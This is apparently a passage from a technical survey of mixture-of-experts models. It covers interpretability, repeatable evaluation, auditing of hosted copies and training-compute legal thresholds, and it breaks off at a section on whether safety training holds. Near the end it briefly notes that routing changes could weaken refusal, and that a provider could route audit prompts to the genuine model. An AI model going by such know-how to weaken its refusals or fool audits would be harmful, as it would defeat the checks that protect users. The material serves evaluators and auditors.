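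*The Router Already Knows* (Bistras and Johnson, 2026) gives each expert in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own dictionary of 512 features. The model runs 8 of 128 experts per token, and the method keeps up to four features from the dictionary of each expert the router selects. A token can therefore use up to 32 of the 65,536 features without a second router to choose among them.

They compared this with three other arrangements. Two assigned a dictionary to each position in the router's ranking instead of to each expert, from the highest-scoring position to the eighth. The third kept one dictionary per expert but reshuffled the pairing of dictionaries and experts for every text. The table shows the share of variation in the experts' outputs that each arrangement reproduced.

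| Arrangement | Autoencoder | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| One dictionary per expert | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| One per rank, same total number of features | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| One per rank, same number of features to choose from | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| One per expert, shuffled | 0.387 | 0.118 |

Giving a dictionary the expert's identity clearly helps, but part of the benefit comes from geometry. Each expert here has 704 neurons, so its outputs can vary in at most 704 of the model's 2,816 dimensions, and identifying the expert narrows down where the output can lie. Bistras and Johnson have not measured how much of the gain this explains, or whether people can interpret the features. Several dictionaries might also learn the same feature, which would make a list of features misleadingly long. The training run was short, at 10 million tokens, and even the best transcoder left 57 per cent of the variation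 unexplained.

### Tracing circuits when routes can change

A missing share that large is a problem for circuit tracing, which tries to show how features in one layer produce features in later layers and finally the answer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the usual procedure for dense models. The software replaces each feed-forward network with its transcoder and adds an error term for whatever the transcoder missed. It then builds a graph of the links between active features. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines the strength of a link from feature s to feature t as

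$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where a is the activation of s and w is the effect of one unit of s on t. A feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6.

In an MoE, w depends on which experts run. A graph built with the selected experts held fixed can explain how the model produced its answer using those experts, but not why the router selected them. To explain the selection as well, the graph has to treat it as another result, for example by tracing which features raised an important expert's margin over the cut-off. Another option is to change the model. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) proposes an architecture in which routing depends on a separate record, so that an auditor can follow each write to it.

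The router's jumps also break methods that estimate effects from gradients. Suppose gradually replacing an early expert pushes a later router score past the cut-off. The gap between two possible answers grows smoothly by 0.02 before the crossing, jumps by 0.15 when the later expert changes, and grows smoothly by another 0.02 afterward. The real effect is 0.19, but adding up gradients along the way misses the jump and gives only 0.04, however many points the software samples.

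Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured such errors in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B. They replaced one to three experts at the last token of multiple-choice questions and compared the predicted and actual changes in the answers' scores. Raising the number of gradient samples from 5 to 20 hardly reduced the error. But when they held the later experts fixed, the average error of the five-sample method fell from 0.055 to 0.0002 in the Qwen model and from 0.12 to 0.001 in the Gemma model. The replacements still had more than 90 per cent of their usual effect, so the error came almost entirely from changes in later routes.

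Freezing the choice of experts may not always make attributions add up correctly. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) studied Integrated Gradients, a method whose contributions should sum to the total change in the output. Freezing the choice of experts brought the gap between the sum and the actual change close to zero in some MoE architectures, but in the softmax-routed models tested, the gap was not reliably low with either frozen or free routing.

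Xu and colleagues also built a predictor that estimates the later switches. Its error was 22 to 63 per cent lower than that of the five-sample method. The predictor currently takes more computation than making the replacement and running the model, so the direct test is usually better for interpreters with access to the weights.

### An order of work

Suppose an interpreter wants to know how Qwen3-30B-A3B writes code. Working from large units to small ones keeps the expensive steps for last:

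1. **Expert.** Record the routes and the size of each expert's output on code and on several other kinds of text. Shortlist the experts that contribute more on code. In this model, over-represented experts averaged about 21 of the 128 in each layer.
2. **Neuron.** Score the neurons in every expert, because about a sixth of the neurons selected for only one group lie outside its over-represented experts. Keep those that also score highly on a second set of documents, and read passages with moderate activations as well as the strongest.
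3. **Feature.** Train a dictionary only for experts whose important neurons respond to several unrelated things. In the later layers of the dense models that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied, features that closely matched a single neuron often accounted for around half of all feature activity, so a dictionary may partly rediscover what step 2 found for free.
4. **Intervention.** Switch off the candidate neurons or features and measure the loss on code, mathematics, Chinese and ordinary prose. Repeat with equally many random neurons, and with neurons that are just as important overall but not particularly important for code.

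The interpreter should run the last step twice, once with routing free to change and once with the later experts held fixed. If performance on code drops much less with fixed routes, the neurons matter largely because they affect which experts run next. If it drops about as much, their effect passes mainly through the experts that were already running. If performance on mathematics and prose drops as much as performance on code in both runs, the neurons are general rather than specific to code.

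## Running evaluations that can be repeated and that cover the experts

An evaluator who compares two models needs to know how much each model's results vary between identical runs. Language models normally pick each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer, but in practice the answers often differ.

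*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which Qwen3-235B-A22B was asked the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. The first 102 tokens were always the same. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Most of the variety came from later splits.

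### How other users' requests change an answer

The cause is rounding, which makes a total depend on the order in which the numbers are added. The same effect makes generating and training systems disagree in reinforcement learning. A server processes many requests together, and its software divides up the sums in whatever way is fastest for that batch size. If the whole batch is the same, the result is the same. But users can't control how many other people are using the server, so the variation looks random to them.

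The changed total can then change which of two nearly tied experts is chosen. The bfloat16 format can represent 0.5 and 0.5039 but nothing in between. Suppose expert B's score is exactly 0.5, and expert C's is the sum of 0.5, 0.001 and 0.001. Adding from left to right first gives 0.501, which rounds to 0.5, and adding the second 0.001 gives 0.5 again for the same reason. The experts tie, and the software might choose B because it comes first in the list. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.002, and the total of 0.502 rounds up to 0.5039, so the software chooses C. Real software usually keeps more digits while it adds, so the scores have to be much closer for this to happen.

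*MoE Pretraining* (2026) confirms that routing changes start with near-ties. It compared training runs that differed only in tiny numerical details. Early in training, a random routing decision that had changed between runs had a smaller margin than a random unchanged one 97 to 100 per cent of the time.

*Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Rastegar, 2026) defines two useful quantities for a router that selects one expert: the margin between the top two scores, and the share of inputs whose margin is below some small value. For top-k routing, the relevant margin is between the last expert selected and the first one rejected. Even if only one routing decision in 1,000 is a near-tie, a 1,000-token answer from DeepSeek-V4-Pro contains about 58 of them, because the model has 58 layers with learned routers.

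Other requests can change a token's routing even without rounding differences. If a server limits each expert's capacity, one user's token can take an expert's last place and displace another user's token. *XShare* (2026) speeds up serving by choosing experts for the batch as a whole, so a token's experts depend on the other requests by design.

### What routing adds to the problem

Dense models can also give different answers to the same prompt. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through the dense model Qwen3-8B, both by itself and in four different batches. In a batch of eight, the answer changed from the 58th token onwards, while in the other three batches it was the same as when the prompt ran by itself. In any language model, a rounding difference can decide between two possible next tokens when their scores are nearly equal.

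The reinforcement learning experiments by Ma and colleagues give the best available estimate of how much routing adds to the variation between runs. The KL divergence between their two software systems was 2.4 times as large for an MoE model as for a dense one, and replaying one system's routes in the other removed 88 per cent of the gap between the models. However, the experiments compared two software systems rather than two batches on one system, and the dense model differed from the MoE model in more than routing.

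Changing one expert also tends to change which experts later layers select. When Xu and colleagues replaced one to three experts, at least one later layer selected a different set in 91.5 per cent of test cases in a Qwen model and 83.5 per cent in a Gemma model.

A different route doesn't necessarily mean a different answer, though, a point made in the title of *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation* (2026). Large disturbances do affect the output. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added random noise, far larger than rounding errors, to the router's scores, and the token that had been most probable fell further down the ranking as the noise increased.

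Routing therefore probably makes token probabilities less repeatable, but it is unclear how many more answers it changes. The 80 answers about Feynman don't settle this, because Thinking Machines didn't run the same test on a dense model. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) compared mixture-of-experts and dense models at different temperatures. Mixtral stayed reliable and OLMoE got worse, but the OLMoE version had not been trained to follow instructions, and the study included no dense model without that training.

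### Kernels that give the same result in any batch

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU. A deterministic kernel gives the same result whenever it runs on exactly the same batch. An evaluator needs a batch-invariant kernel, which gives a token the same result whatever else is in the batch.

Suppose that, in attention, a token has to combine information from 1,000 earlier positions. When the GPU has few requests, ordinary software might split the work into four parts of 250 to keep the processor busy. When the GPU has many requests, the software might not split the work at all, which changes the order of the additions. A batch-invariant kernel can always use parts of 256, 256, 256 and 232. With these kernels, Thinking Machines got the same answer about Feynman all 1,000 times.

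Batch-invariant software was slower. On Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. The improved version still took 62 per cent longer than ordinary software, though the team had put little work into optimisation.

DeepSeek built batch invariance into its V4 models' training and inference software. It wrote two attention kernels that add numbers in the same order, one that handles a sequence on a single part of the GPU and one that spreads it over several. It also replaced Nvidia's standard matrix multiplication library, which isn't batch-invariant. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the total overhead as minimal but gives no figure. For training, DeepSeek also ensured that experts receive tokens and add up their gradients in the same order on every run, which makes it easier to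 find the numerical cause of a loss spike.

A method with less overhead may be enough when exact repetition isn't essential. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) presents one that reduced output differences between number formats while adding less than 4 per cent to response time in small batches, but it doesn't guarantee identical answers.

Batch-invariant kernels can't make results repeatable if the server drops tokens or chooses experts for the whole batch. Even when they work, they don't make results more representative. A thousand identical answers count as one observation, and a model that always answers safely at temperature zero may answer unsafely at the temperature its users get.

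### How a served copy can differ from the tested one

Many companies host open models, and the copy they serve may not match the one an evaluator tested. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that hosting companies can save money by serving a smaller or quantised version.

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Routing over a Fixed Pool of Quantized Mixture-of-Experts Instances*, quantised all 6,144 experts of a Qwen model and measured the loss on 88 prompts. The loss rose by an average of 0.05 at 4 bits, 0.18 at 3 bits and 0.94 at 2 bits. The 4-bit increase is nearly as large as the 0.067 gap between the best and worst routing rules in Sun and colleagues' comparison. At 3 bits the median increase was only 0.14, so the loss rose much more on some prompts than on the typical one.

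DeepSeek trained V4's routed experts to work at 4 bits, so a 4-bit copy of those experts is the original version rather than a downgrade.

A provider can also run fewer experts per token. *BrownoutMoE* (2026) does this to serve more requests. It more than doubled throughput in software that handles each expert separately. With fused kernels, which combine that work, peak throughput hardly changed, so a provider with efficient software has less reason to do it. If a provider cut the number of experts only at busy times, an evaluator who ran tests at night would get a better model than most users do.

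Another option is to delete experts. *Communication-Aware Placement and Pruning for Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Inference* (2026) proposes pruning to speed up serving. As with the neuron pruning described earlier, the damage could be very uneven.

Many differences in results are simply due to mistakes. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran Kimi K2 on the vLLM software and at first got very different results from the official service when the model had to call outside tools. It recommends copies of the model with updated chat templates, the files that turn a conversation into the text the model reads. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) found quantised models in public registries that didn't work at all.

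### Conformance tests and outside audits

Moonshot AI developed the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a conformance test for its Kimi models, after users reported odd benchmark scores. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* (2026) attributes many of these cases to wrong sampling settings, but also reports widespread differences between the official service and others. The test has six parts, covering sampling settings, reading text in images, questions about images, long mathematics answers, tool calls and programming. It includes long answers because damage from quantisation and faults in the stored attention data can go unnoticed in short ones. The full test takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

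A test should cover more than one measure. In November 2025, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* recorded 1,958 tool calls on its official service and 1,703 on a service run by Fireworks, another provider. Every call on both was in the correct format, so a format check alone would have found no difference. If the test used about 4,000 requests, two identical services would rarely differ by more than about 90 calls, so chance doesn't explain the gap of 255. Moonshot's own faster version differed from its standard one by only 26 calls.

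Outsiders can audit a service using only the text it returns. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) sent each of 12 prompts about 50 times and compared each answer's frequency with its probability from DeepSeek's official service. It measured the difference as a KL divergence. For example, if two answers have official probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent and the tested service gives them 80 and 20 per cent of the time, the divergence is 0.09.

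The official service's divergence from itself was almost exactly zero. The six outside services had divergences between 0.12 and 0.57, and chance is very unlikely to explain any of them. These differences are large, since a service that always gave the first answer when the official probabilities were 60 and 40 per cent would have a divergence of 0.51.

It is less clear that the differences matter to users. They had little relation to accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. One service's pass rate on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on computer tasks, fell from 82.6 per cent on the quarter of tasks that used the model least to 13.6 per cent on the quarter that used it most. But longer tasks tend to be harder with any provider, and the gap between this service and the comparison service didn't grow steadily with length. The audit also doesn't show what a provider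 changed.

Earlier audits found similar problems. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the hosted Llama models deviated from the original weights. Honest providers also differ because they use different hardware and software, so *API-TAIL* (2026) compares each service with a range of legitimate set-ups. For each of the 26 honest services it tested, at most 6.9 per cent of audits raised a false alarm. When a provider secretly answered a tenth of requests with another model, *API-TAIL* detected the switch at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 tests.

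Quantisation is harder to detect because the model is otherwise the same. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that whether an auditor can tell a 4-bit copy from a 16-bit one depends on the model and the prompts. A dishonest provider could also recognise the audit's prompts and send only those to the genuine model, so auditors should include prompts that look like ordinary use.

### How much of the model a test set covers

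No test set can cover every route. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sends each token to 6 of 384 experts, which allows about 4.3 trillion combinations per layer. A test with 10 million tokens can use at most one in 430,000 of them.

Covering individual experts is much more realistic. If the router used them evenly, each would process about 156,000 of the 10 million tokens. Covering pairs is also feasible. A layer has 73,536 possible pairs of experts, and each token uses 15 of them, so the average pair would run together about 2,000 times.

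Real test sets use the experts less evenly. Load balancing evens out expert use over the training data, which contains many languages and subjects, but a test set of English exam questions may hardly use some experts. Counting tokens also exaggerates coverage, because tokens from the same document are similar. If an expert processes 1,500 test tokens from only 20 documents, and the model behaves well in all 20, the evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate on such documents is below about 14 per cent.

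Some evidence suggests that rarely used experts could affect behaviour that tests miss. Herbst and colleagues found very narrow experts, such as one for the administrative divisions of Iran. A general test might contain almost no text that needs them. In the pruning experiments, neurons that looked unimportant on one collection of text were essential for coding.

Huang and colleagues show mathematically how an average can hide the problem. In their simplified model, a share α of requests goes to a rare expert and the rest go to a common one. The total damage from quantisation is

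$$\Delta Q = \alpha \Delta_r + (1-\alpha) \Delta_c$$

where Δ_r and Δ_c are the average increases in loss on the two kinds of request. If 1 per cent of requests use the rare expert, and quantisation raises their loss by 1.0 but that of the others by only 0.02, the average rises by just 0.03. An evaluator who saw only the average would probably approve the copy, even though it had become much worse for the rare requests.

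There are also reasons to doubt that a single expert could hide a whole behaviour. Most experts seem to do several unrelated things, and most abilities depend on many experts as well as attention. An expert that is rarely used in a test is therefore a sign that the test lacks some kind of text, and is not in itself a sign of danger.

An evaluator can test whether a model fails more often on prompts that use experts the test set missed. The evaluator records routes on a large, varied collection of text, finds passages that use those experts, and writes new prompts based on them. The evaluator then compares the model's failure rate on these prompts with its rate on the same number of ordinary prompts. The two sets should match in language and difficulty, since an unusual language could cause failures regardless of which experts the model uses.

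### A protocol for repeatable evaluations

A thorough evaluation needs one set of runs under controlled conditions and another on the service that people actually use.

1. **Identify the copy.** Record a checksum of the weights, the chat template, the number format, the number of active experts and any capacity limit.
2. **Fix the conditions.** Use the same type and number of GPUs, the same software versions and a temperature of zero. Run one request at a time or use batch-invariant kernels. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) is a useful model, with a single GPU, a fixed software package, one request at a time and twelve random seeds.
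3. **Check that the results repeat.** Run a sample of prompts several times and compare the answers token by token. Any difference means that some condition is still uncontrolled.
4. **Test the real service.** Use the temperature and other settings that users get, and spread the runs over busy and quiet hours. For an open model, run a conformance test as well.

The third step can catch surprising errors. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) gave one locally run model the same programming task 50 times at temperature zero. The last 49 answers were identical, but the first was more than twice as long and included all 73 required tests, while the others included only 34. An evaluator who ran the model only once would have recorded a result that did not recur in the next 49 runs.

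Some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of zero, according to *M-GATE* (2026), which also cites evidence that repeated runs with the same settings can differ by a few percentage points. Moonshot requires a temperature of 1 when Kimi K2 Thinking writes out its reasoning.

The number of runs needed depends on the purpose. To measure an average score, the evaluator can start with five runs and calculate the standard deviation between them. If the standard deviation is 2 points, 16 runs reduce the standard error to 0.5 points. Small test sets need more runs, and Kimi averages 32 attempts at each problem in its mathematics test. To be 95 per cent confident that a particular prompt produces a failure less than 1 per cent of the time, the evaluator needs about 300 runs without a failure. These runs need to use random sampling, because repeating the same answer adds no information.

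For the controlled runs, the evaluator should log every token and its probability, the selected experts, the margin at each selection and any dropped assignments. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the selected experts' indices and the margins take up about 850 bytes per token, or 8.5 GB for 10 million tokens. For a hosted service, the evaluator can usually log only the answers, the time, the settings and the model name the provider gives.

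Published results should include the spread of scores as well as the average, and how well the test covered the experts. For example, an evaluator might report that a model averaged 71 per cent over 16 runs, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and that it answered 9 per cent of the questions correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. The evaluator might also report that 94 per cent of the experts ran in at least 100 different test documents, and list the rest.

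## Counting training compute for legal thresholds

Evaluators can test a model only once it exists, so several laws use training compute as an early sign of how capable a model is likely to be. These laws place extra duties on developers whose models exceed a set number of training FLOP. A mixture-of-experts model's training compute depends on its active parameters rather than its total parameters, so a very large one can fall below a threshold that a dense model of the same total size would far exceed.

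### Why laws count compute, and where they draw the lines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain why the threshold uses training compute. Compute combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in a single number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for capability but the most suitable one at present. Developers also know the figure early, because they have to plan the compute before training starts. When the EU's rules began to apply in August 2025, the Commission expected even companies that were only planning to train a model above the threshold to notify it within two weeks.

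| Law | Threshold | Legal effect | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The model is a "frontier model" | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | The same | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | The same | 1 January 2027 for most of the law |

Under the EU law (European Commission, *Article 51*), a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that any model above 10²⁵ FLOP has them. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. A provider can contest the presumption, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Providers of open-source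 models also lose their exemption from some transparency duties when a model poses systemic risk.

California's definition of a frontier model covers general models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York and Illinois use materially identical definitions, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and the heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the start date for California, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives New York's, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* gives Illinois's.

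### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

The usual estimate of training compute is the formula that developers use to size a model:

$$C \approx 6 N_a D$$

Two of the 6 FLOP per active parameter and token are the multiplication and addition needed to run the model. The backward pass uses the other 4, with one multiplication and addition to calculate how the parameter should change and another pair to pass the error back to the previous layer.

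The European Commission's guidelines give a similar formula that uses total parameters, but only for some dense models, whose total and active parameter counts are the same. Applying it to an MoE would overcount compute by including inactive experts. For other designs, the guidelines multiply the number of passes through the model by the number of operations per pass, which for an MoE depends on active parameters.

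With the published figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the formula gives

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is 3 per cent below the EU threshold. A dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters, trained on the same data, would need 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 32 times the EU threshold and about three times the American one. These figures and those in the table below are calculated from published sizes, and are not developers' estimates or legal findings.

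| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Dense model of the same total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49B | 33T | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Kimi K2 | 32B | 15.5T | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13B | 32T | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Marin 535B-A23B | 23B | 18T | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Trinity Large | 13B | 17T | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |

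By this estimate, all five models are below the EU threshold, but their dense equivalents would all be above it. Newer models may exceed the threshold. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would cross the threshold after training on 16 trillion tokens, only slightly more than Kimi K2 was trained on.

### What the formula leaves out

Rounding in the published figures doesn't put DeepSeek-V4-Pro over the threshold. Even if the true figures were as high as 49.5 billion parameters and 33.5 trillion tokens, the result would be 9.95 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But the formula leaves out some of the computation. The table shows how much of each omitted item would add the missing 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and whether that item counts toward the threshold.

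| Omitted item | Amount that would close the gap | EU guidelines | US state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention between tokens | Comparing each token with about 1,700 earlier ones | Counts | Counts |
| Later training on existing text | 1.0 trillion tokens | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning, including writing the answers | 760 billion tokens | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data from a model of the same active size | 3.0 trillion tokens written | Counts | Not mentioned |
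| An abandoned run of the same model | 1.0 trillion tokens | Need not count if it only taught the developers something | Not mentioned |

The attention figure assumes ordinary attention, with heads whose combined width equals the model's. Each earlier token then adds about 4 × 7,168 FLOP per layer when running the model. Training takes three times as much, or 5.2 million FLOP per earlier token over 61 layers. The gap is 9 billion FLOP per token. DeepSeek-V4 uses compressed attention, so its real figure depends on the details of that design.

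A count that leaves out attention understates training compute more for sparse models than for dense ones, because sparsity reduces the arithmetic in the experts but not in attention. By Wan and colleagues' formula, attention over texts of about 8,000 tokens adds about 40 per cent to the simple estimate for the sparse model Ling-mini-beta, but 15 per cent for the dense model that Tian and colleagues compared it with.

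Synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote for training, can add a lot to a model's compute total because the European Commission also counts the samples that a developer discards. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10. At that rate, 300 billion tokens of private synthetic text in the final dataset, less than 1 per cent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training data, would be enough to close the model's gap. Developers need not count publicly accessible synthetic data.

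Whether later training counts can depend on how the developer organises it. In distillation, a model learns to imitate one or more teacher models, as DeepSeek-V4 did with its specialists. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teachers, so reinforcement learning would count if the developer applied it directly to the final model but not if it was applied to a teacher. The state laws count the compute for later changes that a developer makes to an earlier model, and their definitions don't address teachers separately.

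When DeepSeek rolled back its training run after loss spikes, it discarded some updates and repeated the steps. The guidelines count compute that contributes directly to parameter updates, but don't specify whether discarded updates still count. If they do, repeating 3 per cent of the run would be enough to exceed the threshold.

Low-precision arithmetic doesn't help a developer stay below it, because under the guidelines every operation counts equally, however many bits it uses.

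Counting nearly all of these omitted items would raise the total, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro's full training compute is more likely above 10²⁵ FLOP than below it. Only DeepSeek has the records needed to determine whether the legal count exceeds that threshold.

Even a provider with complete records is somewhat uncertain about its training compute. The European Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported estimate, if the developer documents its assumptions. With an estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴, the true value could therefore be anywhere from 6.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.26 × 10²⁵.

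The guidelines' hardware method has the same difficulty. It multiplies the number of processors by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved:

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

The Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second for Nvidia's H100 processor. A run of 5.5 million processor-hours comes to 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 50 per cent utilisation, but 1.02 × 10²⁵ at 52 per cent. Neither method can resolve a 3 per cent difference when its inputs are rounded.

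### The case that sparsity weakens the measure

A compute threshold is useful only if models trained with similar compute have roughly similar capabilities. This does not hold across sparse and dense models, because a sparse model can reach the same loss as a dense one with much less compute. A threshold suited to dense models will therefore miss some sparse models that are just as capable.

The difference between 9.7 × 10²⁴ and 3.2 × 10²⁶ exaggerates the problem, though, because a dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would use 33 times as much arithmetic per token and would probably be much better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Efficiency leverage is a fairer correction because it compares models with equal loss. With the leverage of 7 that Tian and colleagues predicted for a smaller budget, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would match a dense model trained with about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Extending their law to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's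 own design and budget gives a leverage of 17 and a dense equivalent of 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above even the American threshold. This second estimate is unreliable because it extrapolates far beyond the compute in their experiments.

Developers can also add capacity with little effect on the compute count. Doubling the routed experts in DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 768 per layer would add about 1.5 trillion parameters. If the router still selected six, the only extra active parameters would be in the router, and the estimate would rise by 0.3 per cent. The studies of model size suggest that the larger model would store more facts, though it might not reason any better.

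Sparsity is only one of many improvements, including better data and training methods, that let developers do more with the same compute. It also affects where a legal threshold should be set more than how models rank in capability. The largest current models are all about equally sparse, so among them a model with much more training compute is still likely to be more capable. Training compute is a less reliable guide to capability when a regulator compares a very sparse model with a dense one.

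Training compute near the threshold also doesn't show that a model has high-impact capabilities, which the EU defines by comparison with the most advanced models. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that its largest model is about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. If that self-assessment is right, a presumption based on compute could be too strict for this model while missing others that have such capabilities.

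### Revising the line and designating models below it

Recital 111 of the EU law, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, describes the figure as an initial threshold, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve and supplemented with benchmarks. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary through a delegated act, which doesn't require a new law. The threshold in the official text was still 10²⁵ as of 27 July 2026.

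American states have less flexibility. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and may recommend changes, according to the National Law Review. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but lawmakers replaced this power with recommendations to the legislature, according to a California Assembly analysis.

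New York changed its definitions quickly. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended one in March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how the amendment dropped tests based on training cost and adopted California's approach, including the revenue test for large developers. But the 10²⁶ figure stayed the same, so the amendment is evidence that a legislature can act quickly, but not that it will keep the figure up to date.

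Revising the threshold also can't fully solve the problem of sparsity, because a line low enough to catch every capable sparse model would catch weaker dense ones too. The EU has a better remedy. The Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the dataset, and the kinds of input and output. The Commission could so take DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion total parameters into account. California's bill, by contrast, excludes models below the compute threshold, according to the State Assembly's analysis.

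The strongest reason to keep counting compute is that a rough estimate takes only a few minutes and two published numbers, while capability tests take longer, can miss rare behaviour and can't be run until the model is trained. As training budgets grow, more sparse models should also cross the legal thresholds. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

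Training compute is therefore useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, but an estimate just below the threshold does not show that a model is safe. With a 30 per cent margin of error, a model with estimated compute between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵ FLOP could fall on either side of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. Regulators should ask for detailed records for models in that range, and consider designating a sparse model if it also performs strongly in tests.

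### What would let an outsider check an estimate

Total and active parameters and the number of pretraining tokens are enough for the rough estimate. To check a model close to a threshold, an outsider would also need:

- the exact active count, and whether it includes the vocabulary table and any extra modules used only in training;
- the attention design and the number of tokens trained at each text length;
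- the number of tokens written and trained on during later training, including reinforcement learning;
- the amount of private synthetic data, including discarded samples, and the active size of the model that wrote it;
- the type of processor, total processor-hours and average utilisation;
- a list of runs, repeated steps and teacher models that the developer left out of the count.

Small details matter when the gap is 3 per cent. For example, DeepSeek-V4 trains modules that predict tokens beyond the next one. If the published active parameter count doesn't already include them, one module the size of an ordinary layer would add about 1.6 per cent to the compute, about half the gap.

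The hardware figures are especially useful because they give a separate estimate of the same total. If the processor-hours imply much more compute than the parameters and tokens do, the developer has probably left out some training or overstated utilisation. This comparison is valid only if both estimates cover the same work, so the list of exclusions is essential.

Current laws don't make this information public. Under the EU law, a provider's notification includes its estimated compute, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, but the notification goes to the Commission. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to publish a transparency report with items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. Neither requirement covers parameters,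 tokens or compute.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same gap, but it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor would have access to all materials reasonably necessary to check compliance, and could compare the developer's estimate with its training records if the audit covers whether a model is above the threshold. However, the act would not require a developer to hire an auditor if the developer's own estimate is below the threshold.

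## Checking that safety training holds

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, usually by fine-tuning it on example refusals or by rewarding safe answers. In a mixture-of-experts model, refusal could be spread across the whole network or depend on a few experts. If it depends on a few, a later change that sends requests to other experts could weaken refusal, even though those few experts remain in the model.

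*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) concludes that refusal is spread unevenly across the model, and that routing statistics do not reliably identify where it is located. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) finds that most of Mixtral's experts process both harmful and harmless prompts, while a few are used more for one kind than the other. That study used only 20 prompts to compare 256 experts, so some of the differences are probably due to chance.

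### Two explanations of a refusal

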